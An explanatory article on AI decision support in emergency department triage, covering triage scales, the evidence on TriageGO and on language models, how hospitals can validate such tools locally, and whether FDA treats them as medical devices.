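# AI decision support in clinical triage: use, records and accountability

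## How emergency triage works and where an AI recommendation enters

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments need it because patients often arrive faster than staff can treat them, and the order of arrival is a poor guide to who is in danger. In most departments, a nurse sorts patients within minutes by giving each one an acuity level, usually a number from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

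Some hospitals now use software that recommends a triage level or flags the nurse's choice for review, though the nurse or doctor still makes the decision. This is a form of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Much of it counts as artificial intelligence because its developers fitted a model to the records of past patients instead of writing rules by hand.

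### From the door to a level

According to Nova Scotia Health's guide for patients, a triage nurse or paramedic usually asks what has brought the person in, what conditions they already have and what medicines they take, then measures vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure and assigns a triage number. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five.

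The triage level affects where patients go as well as when they are seen. A level 1 patient goes straight to a treatment room, where staff start work without waiting for a full set of vital signs. For a level 2 patient, the triage nurse usually alerts the nurse in charge right away. Some departments send patients with minor problems to a separate "fast-track" area. The other patients wait, and staff see the more urgent ones first.

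An urgent triage level does not guarantee that a doctor will see the patient quickly. In *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (2026), doctors met the target time for only 23.8% of level 1 patients and 14.7% of level 2 patients. The study measured waits up to the doctor's first entry in the medical record. Doctors may well treat very sick patients before writing anything, so the true waits were probably shorter.

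Most American nurses assign each patient's triage level using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which sets out the fifth version, 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the ESI. The nurse works through four decision points, A to D. The handbook illustrates how these fit together with practice cases, including one in which a 28-year-old woman has pain across her abdomen and had her last period eight weeks ago.

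At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or a blood transfusion. If so, the nurse assigns level 1 and the process ends. Tests do not count as interventions, so needing an urgent brain scan does not by itself make a patient level 1. This woman does not need a lifesaving intervention, so the nurse moves on.

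Point B covers patients who could soon get worse. The nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused or drowsy, and whether they are in severe pain or distress. Any of these can justify level 2. In the handbook's solution, the woman moves on to the next step. But the handbook also lists a possible ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb) as an example of a high-risk situation, so a nurse who connected her pain with her missed period could reasonably assign level 2 here.

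At point C the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will need before a doctor can decide whether to admit or discharge her. Two blood tests count as one resource because both are laboratory work, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets, prescriptions and crutches count as none. Patients who need no resources are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. Abdominal pain like this usually requires blood tests, fluids through a drip and a scan, so the woman is provisionally level 3.

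At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs. For an adult, the nurse reconsiders the level if the heart rate is above 100 beats a minute, the breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute or the blood oxygen is below 92%. The woman's heart rate is 120, her breathing rate is 22 and her blood pressure is low, at 92/50. The nurse moves her up to level 2 because she could be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

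In the last step, the nurse reconsiders the patient's level but does not automatically raise it. Another patient in the handbook, aged 34, also has abdominal pain. Her heart rate is 102, just over the limit, but her other signs are normal and she stays at level 3. Much of the ESI depends on this kind of judgment, so two competent nurses can follow every step and choose different levels, as can a nurse and a computer program.

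Other countries use other five-level scales, which differ from the ESI mainly in setting waiting times. The Manchester Triage System gives each level a colour and a maximum wait. The Manchester Triage Group's manual, *Emergency Triage*, lists these waits as zero for red, 10 minutes for orange, 60 for yellow and 120 for green. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale also has target times. Its users start from age, main complaint and a quick first impression and then apply modifiers, according to *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool* (2026). Paramedics in Ontario use this scale too, so a patient there may arrive with a level already assigned.

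The scales also change. The ESI reached its fifth version in 2023, and the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians (CAEP) has reported the national introduction of a major revision of the Canadian scale, published in 2025. A tool built on levels that nurses assigned before such a change may reflect the old rules.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the patient's condition warrants. Overtriage means giving a more urgent one.

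Undertriaged patients wait longer for care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured the delays for 5,929 patients at 21 Californian hospitals. Among patients with an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, doctors ordered a scan after about 46 minutes for those who were undertriaged and 37 minutes for those who were correctly triaged. The undertriaged patients also spent 64 minutes longer in the department before admission or transfer. Earlier research put the death rate from dissections close to the heart at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin.

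For patients with bleeding around the brain, undertriage was associated with a 33-minute delay in ordering drugs to lower blood pressure, but only about a two-minute delay in ordering a scan. (The paper's abstract swaps the drug delays for the two conditions.) Undertriage may not have caused these delays, because patients with vague symptoms are harder both to triage and to diagnose, and statistical adjustment may not fully separate the effect of undertriage from that of vague symptoms.

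Patients with the type of heart attack that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) were the exception, with a difference of under a minute in time to that test. Nurses at all 21 hospitals follow a protocol for doing the test rapidly, which seems to have protected patients whose triage level was too low. So the harm from a wrong level depends partly on what else the department does for all its patients.

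Overtriage mostly harms other patients. A bed, a nurse and perhaps a round of tests go to someone who could have waited, and if half the waiting room is level 2, staff can no longer tell from the level whom to see first. Reducing either overtriage or undertriage also tends to increase the other. A nurse or a program that assigns level 2 more readily will catch more of the very sick, but will also move up more people who are not very sick.

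### How often nurses get the level wrong

Any claim that software improves triage needs a baseline, and the largest comes from the same research group. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020. They wrote rules for judging each triage level by the care the patient later received. For example, a level 3 patient who needed a critical intervention counted as undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged.

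By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, rating 3.3% as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. The 3.3% figure is low only because critical illness is rare. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had put 65.9% at level 1 or 2. They had put the other third at level 3 or a less urgent level, including patients with septic shock who later needed a breathing tube.

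The 32.2% includes decisions that were not careless, because the rules rely on information that no nurse has when a patient arrives, and some patients deteriorate after triage. Sax and colleagues also separated out the errors most likely to matter, which were undertriage in about 1% of all visits and overtriage in 7%. The study covers the fourth version of the ESI, not the current one.

After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, and Sax and colleagues found a threefold difference in undertriage rates between hospitals.

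Smaller studies give quite different figures. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared the triage levels nurses and paediatric specialists gave 1,505 children in Istanbul. The nurses matched the specialists in 53.1% of cases, went too low in 34.5% and too high in 12.4%. They recognised 48 of the 129 children the specialists put at level 2.

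Undertriage was the more common error in the Istanbul study but the less common one in California. The difference must come partly from the patients, since the Istanbul study excluded injured children and anyone who came by ambulance. The studies also used different standards, with one comparing nurses' decisions with later treatment and the other with a doctor's opinion.

A doctor's opinion is an uncertain standard too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model-Assisted Emergency Triage*, Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024) gave three senior nurses and a senior physician the same notes on 100 adults. Agreement between each nurse and the physician was between 0.20 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aygun and colleagues did not check how closely their specialists agreed with one another.

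The Emergency Nurses Association cites 59% accuracy for nurses using the ESI, and about 43% at decision point B. The second figure calls for some caution because it comes from a 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues on assigning ESI levels by machine learning, and one co-author, Deena Brecher, also contributed to the handbook and works for Mednition, a company that sells triage software. The figure may still be right, but a hospital considering a purchase should measure its own nurses' accuracy, using the same method it will later apply to the tool.

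Some wrong triage levels result from pressure rather than misjudgement. The Association warns that colleagues press triage nurses to lower a patient's level because the department is full, and calls the practice dangerous.

### Where the software comes in

One argument for triage software is that it can use information a nurse cannot look up in two or three minutes. Sax and colleagues found that patients taking insulin or a common type of diabetes tablet had a 30% higher risk of undertriage, and the prescription was usually already in the electronic record. Five kinds of product are designed to use such information.

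| Kind of software | What it works from | When the output appears | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Vital signs, complaint, age, medical history | Usually before the nurse settles on a level | Triage nurse |
| Second check | The same data plus the nurse's level | After the nurse has entered a level | Triage nurse |
| Language model reading the notes | Free text, often with vital signs | Before or after, depending on the set-up | Triage nurse or doctor |
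| Emergency-call alert | The caller's words | During the call | Call-taker or dispatcher |
| Tool for the patient alone | The patient's own answers | Before any contact with staff | Patient |

A computed score and a second check can run on the same model but affect the nurse differently. A second check comes after the nurse has entered a first judgement, which is the level a clinician would assign before seeing the software's recommendation. When the software provides a computed score, as TriageGO does at some American hospitals, that first judgement may never be written down.

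Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can use what patients say as well as what staff measure. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (2026), a model given only structured data undertriaged 68.5% of 400 invented critical cases, compared with 5.5% when it was also given the dialogue. Real patients may describe their symptoms less helpfully than the invented ones did.

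Researchers report overtriage more often than any other error in these models. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a 2026 review of forty studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found this tendency in generative AI. Ben Haim and colleagues saw it in GPT-4, which assigned 58 of their 100 patients to level 2, where the original triage nurses had assigned four. The rate varies a good deal by model. Among the same Istanbul children, ChatGPT 4o overtriaged 9.1% and Grok 3 overtriaged 36.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures can't be used to judge a current product.

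With the first three kinds, a clinician sees the recommendation and makes the decision, unless the hospital lets the output set the triage level automatically. An emergency-call alert, such as a warning that the caller may be describing a cardiac arrest, also goes to a person, but call-takers are not always clinicians. When only the patient sees the recommendation, no professional can disagree if the tool advises someone with a serious illness to stay at home.

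Having a clinician review the AI's recommendation helps only if the clinician still uses their own judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the screen shows level 3 for the woman with abdominal pain and the nurse accepts it despite a heart rate of 120. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when the nurse enters level 3, no warning appears, and nobody looks at the vital signs again.

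The patient's chart would look the same in both cases, with a 3 in the box for the acuity level. It would also look the same if the nurse had never seen the software's output. The Emergency Nurses Association already expects a nurse who changes a level to document the change in the patient's condition, the reason for the new level and what the nurse did about it. Once software is involved, a record has to answer four questions:

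- What did the software recommend?
- Who saw the recommendation?
- What did the clinician decide?
- Why?

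## Checking whether a triage tool is accurate enough to use

A hospital choosing a triage tool has to find out how often the tool's recommendations are right and whether nurses triage better with it than without it. A tool that does well on old records can still cause a good nurse to triage less well. TriageGO, the computed score mentioned above, is a useful example because researchers have published both its design and what happened when three emergency departments adopted it.

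### How TriageGO arrives at a level

TriageGO does not follow the four decision points of the ESI. It estimates how likely certain events are later in the patient's care and converts those probabilities into a level. According to Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, it uses the patient's age, sex, way of arriving, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to predict three outcomes:

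- critical care, meaning that the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision about where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

The developers described the underlying model in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018). The model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort patients by a series of simple questions, such as whether the heart rate is above some value. Each tree learns from a different sample of past patients, and the model combines the trees' predictions.

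The program then compares the probabilities with fixed thresholds. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

The model might give the 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 120 a 3% chance of critical care, an 8% chance of emergency surgery and a 35% chance of admission. (These numbers are invented.) If the surgery threshold for level 2 is 5%, the program recommends level 2. If the threshold is 10%, the program recommends level 3 or a less urgent level, although its estimate of her risk is the same. The inputs do not include the date of her last period, which would make an experienced nurse think of an ectopic pregnancy.

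A hospital cannot look up the real thresholds. Beckman Coulter's white paper *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients* (2023) includes a diagram of the scheme, but the company removed the cutoff values as proprietary. The same document shows a "targeted acuity distribution", with fewer patients at level 3 than nurses had been assigning. If a department's level 3 group shrinks after it adopts the tool, the change is partly a design choice and doesn't show that the new levels are more accurate.

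The 2018 paper has better evidence on accuracy. The developers ran the program on the records of 172,726 visits and set it to assign each level as often as the nurses had. It moved 14,326 patients up from level 3. Of these, 6.2% had needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients in general. The program could evidently find sicker people within level 3, which is a very mixed group. But the visits were already over, so the test could not show what nurses would do with the advice.

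### What happened when nurses used it

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) compared visits to three emergency departments in one American health system during the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced the tool. The study included 174,648 visits.

The main safety result was that, at triage, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who later needed critical care, up from 78.8% before the tool was introduced. The share identified did not change for patients who needed emergency surgery. The share of all visits that nurses placed at level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The table converts these results, and the level 3 counts from Levin and colleagues, into patients per 1,000.

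| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2, per 1,000 visits | 273 | 249 | 24 fewer |
| Level 3, per 1,000 visits | 488 | 397 | 91 fewer |
| Level 4 or 5, per 1,000 visits | 239 | 354 | 115 more |
| Identified at triage, per 1,000 patients who needed critical care | 788 | 831 | 43 more |

The last row counts only critical-care patients, who are a small part of arrivals. If 25 of every 1,000 arrivals need critical care, nurses would have missed about five of them before the change and about four after it. That is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than the movement between levels, which affected more than 100 of every 1,000 patients.

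Identification of critically ill patients improved even though the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell slightly. This is encouraging because a department can always catch more critically ill patients by putting more people at level 2. It is less clear how the patients who moved down fared. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study cannot show whether anyone in the larger low-acuity group came to harm later.

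The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the change the tool caused. The study did not randomly assign patients, nurses or departments, so the before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Levin and colleagues report that the launches took place between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. If the first and last launches were on those dates, the "before" period at those two departments included a winter and the "after" period a summer. The first of those winters also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taylor and colleagues list seasonal trends among their limitations.

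A different mix of patients probably does not explain all of the change between the two periods. Low-acuity visits rose by 12,366 while total visits rose by only 7,840, so the extra visits cannot account for the whole increase in low-acuity visits. But the rise in identifying critical illness was only four percentage points, and season, staffing or the training that came with the launch could account for part of it.

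Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that Beckman Coulter funded the study and owns the tool, having bought the company formed around it. Hinson held a post at Beckman Coulter as well as at Johns Hopkins. These commercial ties are a good reason to want an independent trial, though they don't make the results wrong.

Hospitals may find the effect on patient flow more persuasive than accuracy. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin and colleagues estimate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million between the two 180-day periods if most costs stay fixed as visits increase, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. In an earlier evaluation at Johns Hopkins, patients saw a clinician 10 minutes sooner but left no earlier, according to *HopScore*, a summary for AHRQ, the American government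 agency that funded the evaluation. Faster care is valuable, but a tool could speed up a department by sending more people to the fast track, including some who should not be there.

### Why nurses who agreed more did better

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by agreement rate, which is how often a clinician's final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Nurses with high rates generally outperformed the AI alone, while those with low rates always did worse.

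It is tempting to conclude that nurses should agree more often. An invented example shows why that does not follow. Suppose the AI gives the right level to 80 of 100 patients, and three nurses use it:

- The first nurse overrides it 10 times, always when it is wrong, and chooses the right level each time. She agrees 90% of the time and is right for 90 patients.
- The second overrides it 40 times, correcting 10 errors but replacing 30 right answers with wrong ones. He agrees 60% of the time and is right for 60 patients.
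- The third accepts everything. She agrees 100% of the time and is right for 80 patients, exactly as many as the AI.

Of the first two nurses, the one who agrees with the AI more often is also more accurate. But the first nurse is more accurate than the AI only because of the 10 times she disagreed with it, and she would do worse if she copied the third nurse. A nurse can outperform the AI only by overriding it in the right cases.

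Nurses who often agree with the software may be more accurate because they are more skilled, rather than because the software helps them. A good nurse and a good program both respond to how ill the patient is, so they will often choose the same triage level independently. In a passage quoted in Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted news article, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS". To find out whether agreeing with the software makes nurses more accurate, researchers would need each nurse's judgement before seeing the recommendation, or a trial in which only some nurses saw it.

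A hospital should be just as careful about treating agreement between nurses as evidence of accuracy, because nurses who see the same recommendation will tend to assign the same triage level even when the recommendation is wrong. Beckman Coulter's white paper, for example, presents more consistent levels as a benefit of TriageGO.

### What an AUC leaves open

Vendors and researchers often report accuracy as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who later needed critical care a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

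Ashour, Sami and colleagues pooled four studies of adult patients in a meta-analysis, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (October 2026). The AI models had an average AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration, which means they ranked a patient who had one of these outcomes as higher risk than a patient who did not about 87% of the time. Conventional triage had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies.

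This is good evidence that the models rank patients well, but it is not recent. The four studies appeared between 2018 and 2021, and one of them, *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019), used American survey data from 2007 to 2015. The results also varied a good deal. Ashour and colleagues calculate that a model in a new setting could be expected to have an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922.

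The larger problem is that an emergency department has to choose a threshold rather than compare patients in pairs, and the AUC is an average over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.874 might be used on 10,000 visits, of which 500 involve critical illness. If the risk scores of critically ill patients and other patients follow bell curves of equal width, a low threshold could catch 450 of the 500 and raise about 3,500 false alarms. A high threshold would cut the false alarms to about 800 but catch only 300 of the critically ill patients. The AUC is the same in both cases, even though the nurses' workload would be very different.

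Ashour and colleagues therefore also modelled performance at particular thresholds, using the few studies that reported enough detail. Compared with standard triage, they projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. In a department with 200 visits a day, that would mean one fewer missed case every one to four days and one or two extra false escalations on a typical day. Many departments would accept that exchange. But these figures are projections based on assumed rates of illness, not results observed in patients.

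The studies behind the projections have weaknesses too. Ashour and colleagues judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in the review to be at low risk of bias. Researchers often had not tested the model at other hospitals or had not reported whether its probabilities were realistic. None of the 14 studies in another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, was a prospective or randomised trial. According to that review, an AUC as high as 0.991, which one study of children reported, may be a sign of data leakage. Leakage happens when the model receives information that would not be available at triage, such as a test ordered after a doctor had become worried.

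### Predicting admission is not the same as triage

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison of triage nurses and a model on the same patients at Mount Sinai in New York. Nurses at six hospitals recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. People sometimes take it for a Mayo Clinic study because the published version appeared in one of the clinic's journals.

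The researchers trained the model on 1.8 million earlier visits and tested it on 46,912 new ones. According to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model was right about whether patients would be admitted 85.4% of the time, and the nurses 81.6%. Of every 1,000 admissions, the model predicted 708 and the nurses 648. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

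The Mount Sinai result can be reconciled with that of Taylor and colleagues, whose best nurses outperformed the AI. The Mount Sinai researchers combined two separate predictions statistically, whereas nurses in the TriageGO study could consider the patient and the recommendation together before deciding. The tasks also differed, because the Mount Sinai study predicted admission. Admission is a poor stand-in for urgency, since someone with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day. The Mount Sinai result is therefore a good reason to let a model forecast demand for beds, but much weaker evidence for letting one decide who should be seen first.

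### Tests of language models

Language models need separate testing, partly because they work from free text and developers replace them often. The best-known results are already out of date. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a study in which GPT-4 picked the sicker of two patients 89% of the time. On a smaller sample, it scored 88% and a physician scored 86%. Choosing the sicker of two patients is close to what an AUC measures, and it has the same limitation. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* covers a later test in which OpenAI's o1-preview did better than physicians. Rodman, one of the researchers, nevertheless said the results did not support cutting doctors out or minimising clinical supervision.

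A more recent test, published by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, assessed triage levels directly. The model chose the right ESI level in 56% of cases and undertriaged only 2 of 100, which implies that it overtriaged about 42. The article compares the 56% with 59% for humans, but the human figure comes from a different study. The researchers also judged the model's reasoning against explanations in the ESI handbook. If the cases came from the handbook too, the answers may have been in the model's training data.

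Current models are considerably more capable than GPT-4 or o1-preview and may well triage better. But a hospital cannot infer from greater general ability how often a particular product will leave a patient with sepsis at level 3. It needs that rate for the exact version it is buying, with the vendor's instructions to the model, on notes written by its own staff.

In a 2026 test, a stigmatising label in the description of a patient moved that patient down the queue. The main attraction of a language model in triage is that it can read free text, but this also means the writer's attitudes can influence its output. A model may treat a remark that a patient is "drug-seeking" as clinical information, whereas a nurse may discount it when it comes from a colleague.

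A hospital can test a triage tool for bias by submitting the same case twice, changing only how the patient is described. If the recommended triage level changes even though the medical facts are the same, the tool has a fault that overall accuracy figures would not reveal. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) used this kind of test with 32 patient characteristics, each described once in positive and once in negative terms.

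### The local check before launch

Results from elsewhere can help a hospital decide which tool to try, but they cannot show that it will work locally. TriageGO uses algorithms fitted to each site, so the hospitals that use it do not all have the same model. The safest way to test a tool is to run it silently, which means the software stores a recommendation for every arriving patient but nobody treating the patient can see it.

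The tool should be tested silently, with its recommendations hidden from staff, because a visible recommendation affects the outcome it is supposed to predict. If the tool puts a patient at level 2 and early treatment keeps her out of intensive care, the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Silent testing also shows the hospital how well its nurses triage the same patients without help, judged by the same standard.

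The hospital should compare which patients the nurses and the tool miss, as well as their average accuracy. Suppose the nurses and the tool each miss 50 of the 250 critically ill patients in the test. If they miss the same 50, the tool catches none of the patients the nurses missed. If they have only 20 misses in common, nurses using the tool could miss as few as 20 patients, if they always trusted the right answer, or as many as 80, if they always trusted the wrong one. Clinicians should therefore read the charts of patients on whom the nurse and the tool disagreed, especially those the tool placed at level 4 or 5.

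The next check is calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. Of the patients to whom the model gives a 10% chance of admission, about 10 in 100 should be admitted. A high AUC does not guarantee this. A model that reports half of each patient's true risk still ranks patients in the right order, but someone with an 8% risk of needing surgery appears to have a 4% risk and falls below a 5% threshold. If a vendor will not disclose the probabilities, the hospital can at least check how many patients at each recommended triage level went on to need critical care.

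The hospital should then repeat these checks for different groups of patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* recommends looking at age, language and ethnicity, and at combinations such as older patients from minority backgrounds who face a language barrier. A tool can learn disparities from its training data. One algorithm used the cost of past care as a measure of illness and underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had received less care. Clinicians also decide who is admitted or sent to intensive care, so a model trained on those decisions can learn the same kind of pattern.

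A tool might also narrow such gaps. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) examined this for the TriageGO implementation in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. Ashour and colleagues read the results as a possible reduction in missed high-risk cases among underserved patients, but rated the study at serious risk of bias because it had no control group.

These checks are harder when there are few critical cases. If 2.5% of patients need critical care, 10,000 visits will include about 250 critical cases. A tool that catches 200 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, and the true figure probably lies between 75% and 85%. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would have only about 25 critical cases, and the plausible range would widen to about 60% to 90%. A finding of "no significant difference" between groups would then be very weak evidence that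 the tool is equally accurate for them. Smaller hospitals may need to run the tool silently for longer or combine their results with those of other sites.

Before anyone looks at the results, the hospital should write down which ones would stop the launch. For instance, it might refuse to proceed if the tool places more critically ill patients at levels 3 to 5 than the nurses did, or if it does clearly worse for any group large enough to measure. Deciding afterwards is risky because the hospital will have paid for the software and people will have reasons to explain away bad results.

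The rule should still apply once nurses can see the recommendations, alongside regular monitoring. It should name someone on every shift who can switch the tool off, and list events that require switching it off, such as vital signs failing to reach the software. If the vendor changes the model or its thresholds, the hospital should go back to running the tool with its recommendations hidden from nurses, because the earlier results came from a different version.

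## Establishing what United States rules require

A triage tool that does well in silent testing must also be legal to use. No single American law governs AI in triage, so a hospital's compliance officer has to ask whether the tool is a medical device, what the electronic record software must disclose and store, and what the hospital and its clinicians must do. On December 28, 2026, a federal rule will remove most of the requirements for developers of record software to disclose information about predictive tools.

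### Is the tool a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that meets all four of the section's criteria is called non-device CDS, and FDA does not regulate it as a device. In plain terms, the criteria are:

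1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
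4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody intends the professional to rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one issued on January 6. The guidance is not binding, and none of its examples is a tool that assigns acuity levels in an emergency department, so the compliance officer has to reason from the nearest examples. Suppose the tool takes the vital signs a nurse has just measured, the patient's age and the main complaint, and displays "level 3".

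Whether the tool meets criterion 1 depends on how often the vital signs it uses are measured. FDA does not generally count routine vital signs taken at a single encounter as a pattern, so one set measured on arrival is acceptable. However, FDA classes software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings for signs of deterioration as a device, even when the readings come from the patient's record. A vendor could therefore change the product's legal status by adding a feature that rescores people in the waiting room every hour. FDA accepts that there is a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and two sets of vital signs taken an hour apart fall somewhere along it. Software that reads an electrocardiogram tracing also fails the criterion, but software can use a clinician's written report of the tracing without failing it.

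A triage tool usually meets Criterion 2 easily, because symptoms, past diagnoses and blood pressure readings are all medical information. But FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or published research, to support the relevance of each input. A vendor whose language model uses unexpected features of the nurse's notes may struggle to provide such support.

Criterion 3 requires the user to be a health care professional, a term FDA defines to include registered and licensed practical nurses. A tool that gives its recommendation to the patient is a device, whatever else it does. An emergency-call alert may also be a device if the call-taker holds no health care licence or certificate.

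The tool's single answer is the harder problem under criterion 3. FDA reads the criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a ranked list of treatments, but not software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. Criterion 3 only covers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, so a vendor might argue that an acuity level is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, but that argument could take the product outside the exclusion altogether.

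Under the guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to an article in the National Law Review, FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. This is a problem in triage, where competent nurses can reasonably assign different levels to the same patient.

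FDA's examples also suggest that the allowance does not cover emergencies. Each row below pairs software that FDA would not oversee with a variation that it would.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA would still oversee it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency |
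| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

TriageGO's predictions of critical care and emergency surgery are much closer to the right-hand column than the left.

Criterion 4 is the hardest for any triage tool to meet. FDA expects the software or its labelling to state the intended use and required inputs, and to describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag anything unusual in the patient's data, such as a missing blood pressure reading. A vendor can do this without publishing its source code, but FDA expects an adequate explanation even for a proprietary product.

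A well-written explanation may not be enough, because FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must decide. In FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. In its guidance, FDA links this to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations.

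The officer therefore has to decide whether triage is time-critical. It clearly is for a patient who cannot breathe and clearly isn't for one with a sprained ankle, but the software runs before anyone knows which kind of patient has arrived. Triage itself often takes two or three minutes. FDA's examples of devices include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre and software that alerts staff to possible sepsis. Under FDA's interpretation, a tool that recommends acuity levels to emergency nurses is probably a device too.

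A vendor can reasonably argue the opposite, because the statute does not mention time. Its test is whether the software is meant to let a professional review the basis of a recommendation, and a nurse can check "level 2 because the heart rate is 120" in a few seconds. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, also criticizes FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. Much better evidence on automation bias exists, so this criticism weakens FDA's citation more than its conclusion.

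### What the lawyers disagree about

Before 2026, FDA treated time pressure as a reason for software to fail criterion 3. The January 6 guidance moved most of that discussion to criterion 4, and law firms drew different conclusions from the change.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA's overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged and that the agency has still not defined "time critical". AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* likewise advises that software supporting time-critical decisions remains a device. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues instead that removing automation and time pressure from criterion 3 allows more software to avoid device status.

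Commentators also disagreed about wording that still treated time-critical software as failing criterion 3. The National Law Review article noted at least one such passage in the guidance and suggested that it might be an oversight. Cooley, writing on January 20, took FDA to be spreading the analysis across criteria 3 and 4. Nine days later, FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages, calling it a minor correction to match the January 6 update. That supports the oversight theory, but the correction was incomplete. Several remaining examples, including the one about stroke transfers, still cite time pressure and state that the software fails "Criterion 3 or 4".

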